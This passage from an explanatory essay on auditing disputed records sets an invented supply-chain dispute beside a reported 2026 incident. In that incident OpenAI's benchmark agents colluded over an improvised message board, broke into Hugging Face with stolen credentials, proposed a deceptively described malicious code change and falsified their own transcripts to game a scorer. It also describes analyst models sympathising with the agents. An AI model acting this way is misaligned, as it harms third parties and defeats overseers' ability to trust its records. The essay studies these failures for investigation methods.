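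D needs to see the evidence against it in order to respond, including the signed messages, the counts, and who made each count and with what instrument. D may have a record that A lacks, such as a weighbridge reading, or be able to show that E copied its figure from C. D should also be able to challenge the assumptions, especially the assumption that only one agent can be faulty, since the case against D may depend on that assumption alone.

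Test results need the same scrutiny. D could show that its routes were longer than G's, that nobody checked the starting load, or that six short deliveries in 25 is less unusual for its type of goods than A assumed. D should also be able to ask for a new test by someone neither side pays or chooses alone. If A relied on a language model's reading of the trace, a person should check that reading against the records. Wang and colleagues say their method should assist human analysis and not be used to assign responsibility automatically.

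Disclosing how A tests may help a carrier recognise the next test. A can limit this risk by revealing the details of finished tests and keeping the timing and choice of future ones secret. It should still publish the rule for judging future tests in advance, including how many short deliveries lead to expulsion. Otherwise A could wait until a carrier has a run of bad luck and then set the limit.

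## The investigation of the July 2026 Hugging Face attack

A's dispute is invented, but in July 2026 investigators faced a real failure in which hundreds of language-model agents had broken into Hugging Face. The case was easier than A's in one important way, because a single company, OpenAI, ran all the agents and let outside investigators read their transcripts (execution traces that also contain the agents' raw reasoning). A will never see the reasoning behind D's messages. But the investigators also had to study over a thousand agents, some of which had falsified their own records.

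### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in a shared service for downloading software.

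*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board between July 8 and 13. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and 5% on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

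### Matching two sets of records

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another independent research group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and relied on a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The copy had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, and many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long.

The investigators checked the agents' messages on the board and the transcripts of each agent's actions against each other, because any agent could post under any name and a transcript could have gaps or false entries. When an agent posted a message, its transcript normally recorded the post, so the investigators could trace messages to the agents that wrote them. This made them more confident that each name on the board usually belonged to one agent.

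The agents had also found that the name on a post did not prove who wrote it. One admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began signing their messages, and 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages by the end of July 13. But nothing outside the board confirmed which agent held each key. At least one agent also seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

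The agents may also have altered the board. OpenAI copied it on July 20, after agents had gained enough access to the service to edit or delete entries. Wijk and colleagues found failed attempts to delete messages and no successful ones, but they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy. They think it unlikely that deletions changed the board much, but can't rule it out.

### Estimating how much was missing

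On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Reading these transcripts could not show how much of the relevant activity they covered, so the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of these to their authors. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. The transcripts probably covered only about 30% of the relevant activity.

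For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule to choose transcripts. It supplied all 1,196 transcripts from both models' ExploitGym runs from July 7 to 13 that mentioned the message board. The investigators drew another 100 random messages, and this time they found the exact action behind 93 of them. For six more, they found the agent but not the action. They could not trace the remaining message.

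Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Their random sample of 100 messages supports a figure of at least 95%. If 5% of the messages on the board had come from agents missing from the transcripts, a sample of that size would have included at most one of those messages only about 4% of the time. Because parts of many transcripts were lost, the investigators put the share of activity they could see at a bit over 90%.

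Two of the six partly traced messages came from an agent whose computer had been reset, which wiped some of its recent history. In its reasoning, the agent remarked on messages it had written but did not remember sending. Questioning this agent would not have helped, because it had lost its record of what it did.

This sampling method can only measure coverage of the message board. Agents also exchanged files through an outside service and through Hugging Face itself. An agent that used only those channels would have been missing from both the copy of the board and the new transcripts, which OpenAI chose because they mentioned the board. The investigators' searches suggest that such channels carried a small minority of the communication.

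### Working out the order of events

The transcripts recorded roughly when each agent started and stopped, but not when it took each action. The investigators looked for places where an agent had seen the current time, for example in a website's reply. If an agent saw the time *tₐ* at step *a* and *t_b* at step *b*, they estimated the time of a step *k* in between as:

*tₖ* = *tₐ* + (*t_b* − *tₐ*) × (*k* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*)

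For example, if the agent saw 12:00 at step 100 and 12:10 at step 120, step 105 happened at about 12:02:30. The formula assumes that every step takes equally long.

To test the estimation method, the investigators hid one known time and estimated it from the others. Over about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. But most of these tests were easy because known times tend to be close together.

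OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The agent had seen the time for ten of them, and those times were right to within seconds. The other ten times were estimates, right to within a few minutes. This check is valuable because it did not depend on the transcripts, some of which contained false entries.

The estimates were good enough to follow the attack from hour to hour. On July 11, the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. Establishing which agent did something first was harder. At least three agents appear to have falsified entries before the agent whose method later spread, and Wijk and colleagues can't tell whether other agents overlooked these earlier falsifications or the estimated times are wrong.

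### Falsified entries

The agents wanted to falsify their transcripts because they believed an automated scorer would read them to check how they had solved their tasks. OpenAI had not set up such a check. The investigators found at least 96 transcripts, or roughly 7%, with falsified entries. The true number is probably higher, because the language model that searched for these entries missed several cases that the investigators found in other ways. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests. In one, a command that should have produced the word "REAL" appeared to produce "SPOOFTEST".

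Wijk and colleagues had several reasons to think that larger falsifications were unlikely:

- They would have expected to find some cases in between the crude tests they saw and a falsification good enough to hide itself.
- The agents had to prepare their falsifications, and the preparations were visible in the transcripts.
- The agents shared their discoveries on the board, and the investigators saw no message announcing a larger success, though they did not search thoroughly for one.
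- The agents discussed falsification openly in their reasoning, and a search found no sign that they had tried to disguise the reasoning itself.

All these reasons assume that an agent capable of a larger falsification would still have left traces of it or talked about it. A good enough falsification might not show in a transcript, so the investigators could not rule one out.

The message board gave some protection against deletion. If an agent had erased part of its transcript, the investigators would have found messages on the board that they could not trace to its transcript. But they could not have used the board to detect a false result that the agent never mentioned there. A tamper-evident log would not have helped either, because the entries were already false when they were written.

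### When the analyst resembles the suspects

The three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The copies produced well over a thousand pages of reports, and the investigators could check only part of them.

Some of the analysts' errors were ordinary. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

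The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. One analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analyst to review the case, it replied that the first analyst might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change. Both analysts were copies of one model, so the second opinion was not independent.

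Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an analyst lied, but they aren't confident they would have noticed a lie. GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents in the attack, and reading about that cooperation might have made it more likely to protect them.

This problem is worst when an analyst reports finding nothing. If it reports the action behind a message, a person can check the transcript, but a person would have to repeat the whole search to check that nothing was missed. On the earlier visits, a search for deception missed the falsified entries, and the investigators learned of them only on the third visit. They also report that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people and that no agent tried to alert a human. Both findings depend on searches that turned up little, so they are less certain than the tracing of messages. An investigator can measure how much such searches miss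 by planting known falsifications and counting how many the analysts find.

Another option is to use a model from a different developer as the analyst. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company analysed more than 17,000 recorded events with GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights that it ran on its own computers. It had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands in the logs. Hugging Face did not yet know which model had attacked it, so its analyst was unrelated to the attacker only by luck. A could do this deliberately by giving the same records to models from several developers and looking into any differences between their answers.

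### What OpenAI kept out of reach

OpenAI decided what the investigators could study. The official period ran from June 26 to July 13, but almost all the records came from July 7 or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also gives the period as starting on July 7. The scope excluded earlier message boards that agents had used during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards.

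OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public one. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions, except for removals disclosed in the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigators also disclose that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future and that this influenced some of their wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

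Some gaps were unrelated to OpenAI's restrictions. Around 01:30 on July 12, many agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that an analyst had identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators don't know why, and they can't tell what answers those agents would have submitted.

The most serious restriction was that the investigators could not run the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted, so they could not change one condition and see whether the agents still attacked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access that METR considers necessary for a thorough investigation: running the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data. The investigators had nearly complete transcripts and spoke with nine researchers, but they also could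 not search the research model's training data.

### Where the accounts disagree

OpenAI's own technical report, published the same day, covers much of what the investigators could not examine. It traces the improvised message boards to May and describes how cheating became more common during the training that led to the research model. It also gives evidence that impossible tasks contributed to the attack. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board, so impossible tasks were probably not the only cause.

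After the attack, OpenAI also tested the models with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products. In these preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into outside systems fell more than a hundredfold. The outside investigators could not run this kind of experiment. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their task.

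The two reports seem to contradict each other on whether agents managed to falsify logs. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues, who worked from transcripts OpenAI gave them, say agents altered entries in those transcripts. Both could be true if the graders and monitors use logs other than these transcripts, but neither report states that they do. Wijk and colleagues instead guessed that a scorer, if OpenAI had used one, would have read transcripts like theirs.

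The accounts also differ on motive. Hugging Face inferred in a later analysis that the attacker wanted to steal the solutions to its test (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI likewise describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions. The outside investigators had an analyst read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analyst judged that about 60% mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators did not check these labels closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. The agents' actions fit either motive, since both would lead an agent to search for data about the test.

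### What an outsider could repeat

Hugging Face had no inside access, but according to the analysis that Schneier quotes, it reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions over four and a half days. It recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside computer they had taken over and compared them with its own logs. It could tell what the attacker had reached and when, but it wrote about "the agent" when there had been about 700, and it could not name the model in its first report.

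The two companies connected their cases by comparing details. On July 17, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in there affected OpenAI's data. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in, and it had also come across the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Similarly, if C recorded the serial number of every unit and the missing forty later turned up for sale, A could match the numbers and try to trace who had sold them.

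A could also use some of the methods that METR and Redwood used inside OpenAI.

| Step | What the investigators used | What A could use |
|---|---|---|
| Match two sets of records | The message board and the transcripts | C's dispatch notes and D's signed receipts |
| Estimate what is missing | Random messages from the board, traced to transcripts | Random deliveries from A's dock records, looked up in D's log |
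| Put events in order | Times that agents had seen | Times from the gate, the weighbridge and the dock |
| Find false entries | Obvious tests and the agents' reasoning | Contradictions with records that D does not control |
| Work out motives | The agents' reasoning | Nothing comparable |

Suppose D gives A a log of 500 past deliveries, and checking each one against the paperwork takes an hour. A can check a random sample of 100, but has to draw it from its own dock records, because a sample from D's log could never include a delivery that D left out. If all 100 appear in D's log, the log is probably missing less than 3% of the deliveries, since a larger gap would have shown up in the sample more than 95% of the time.
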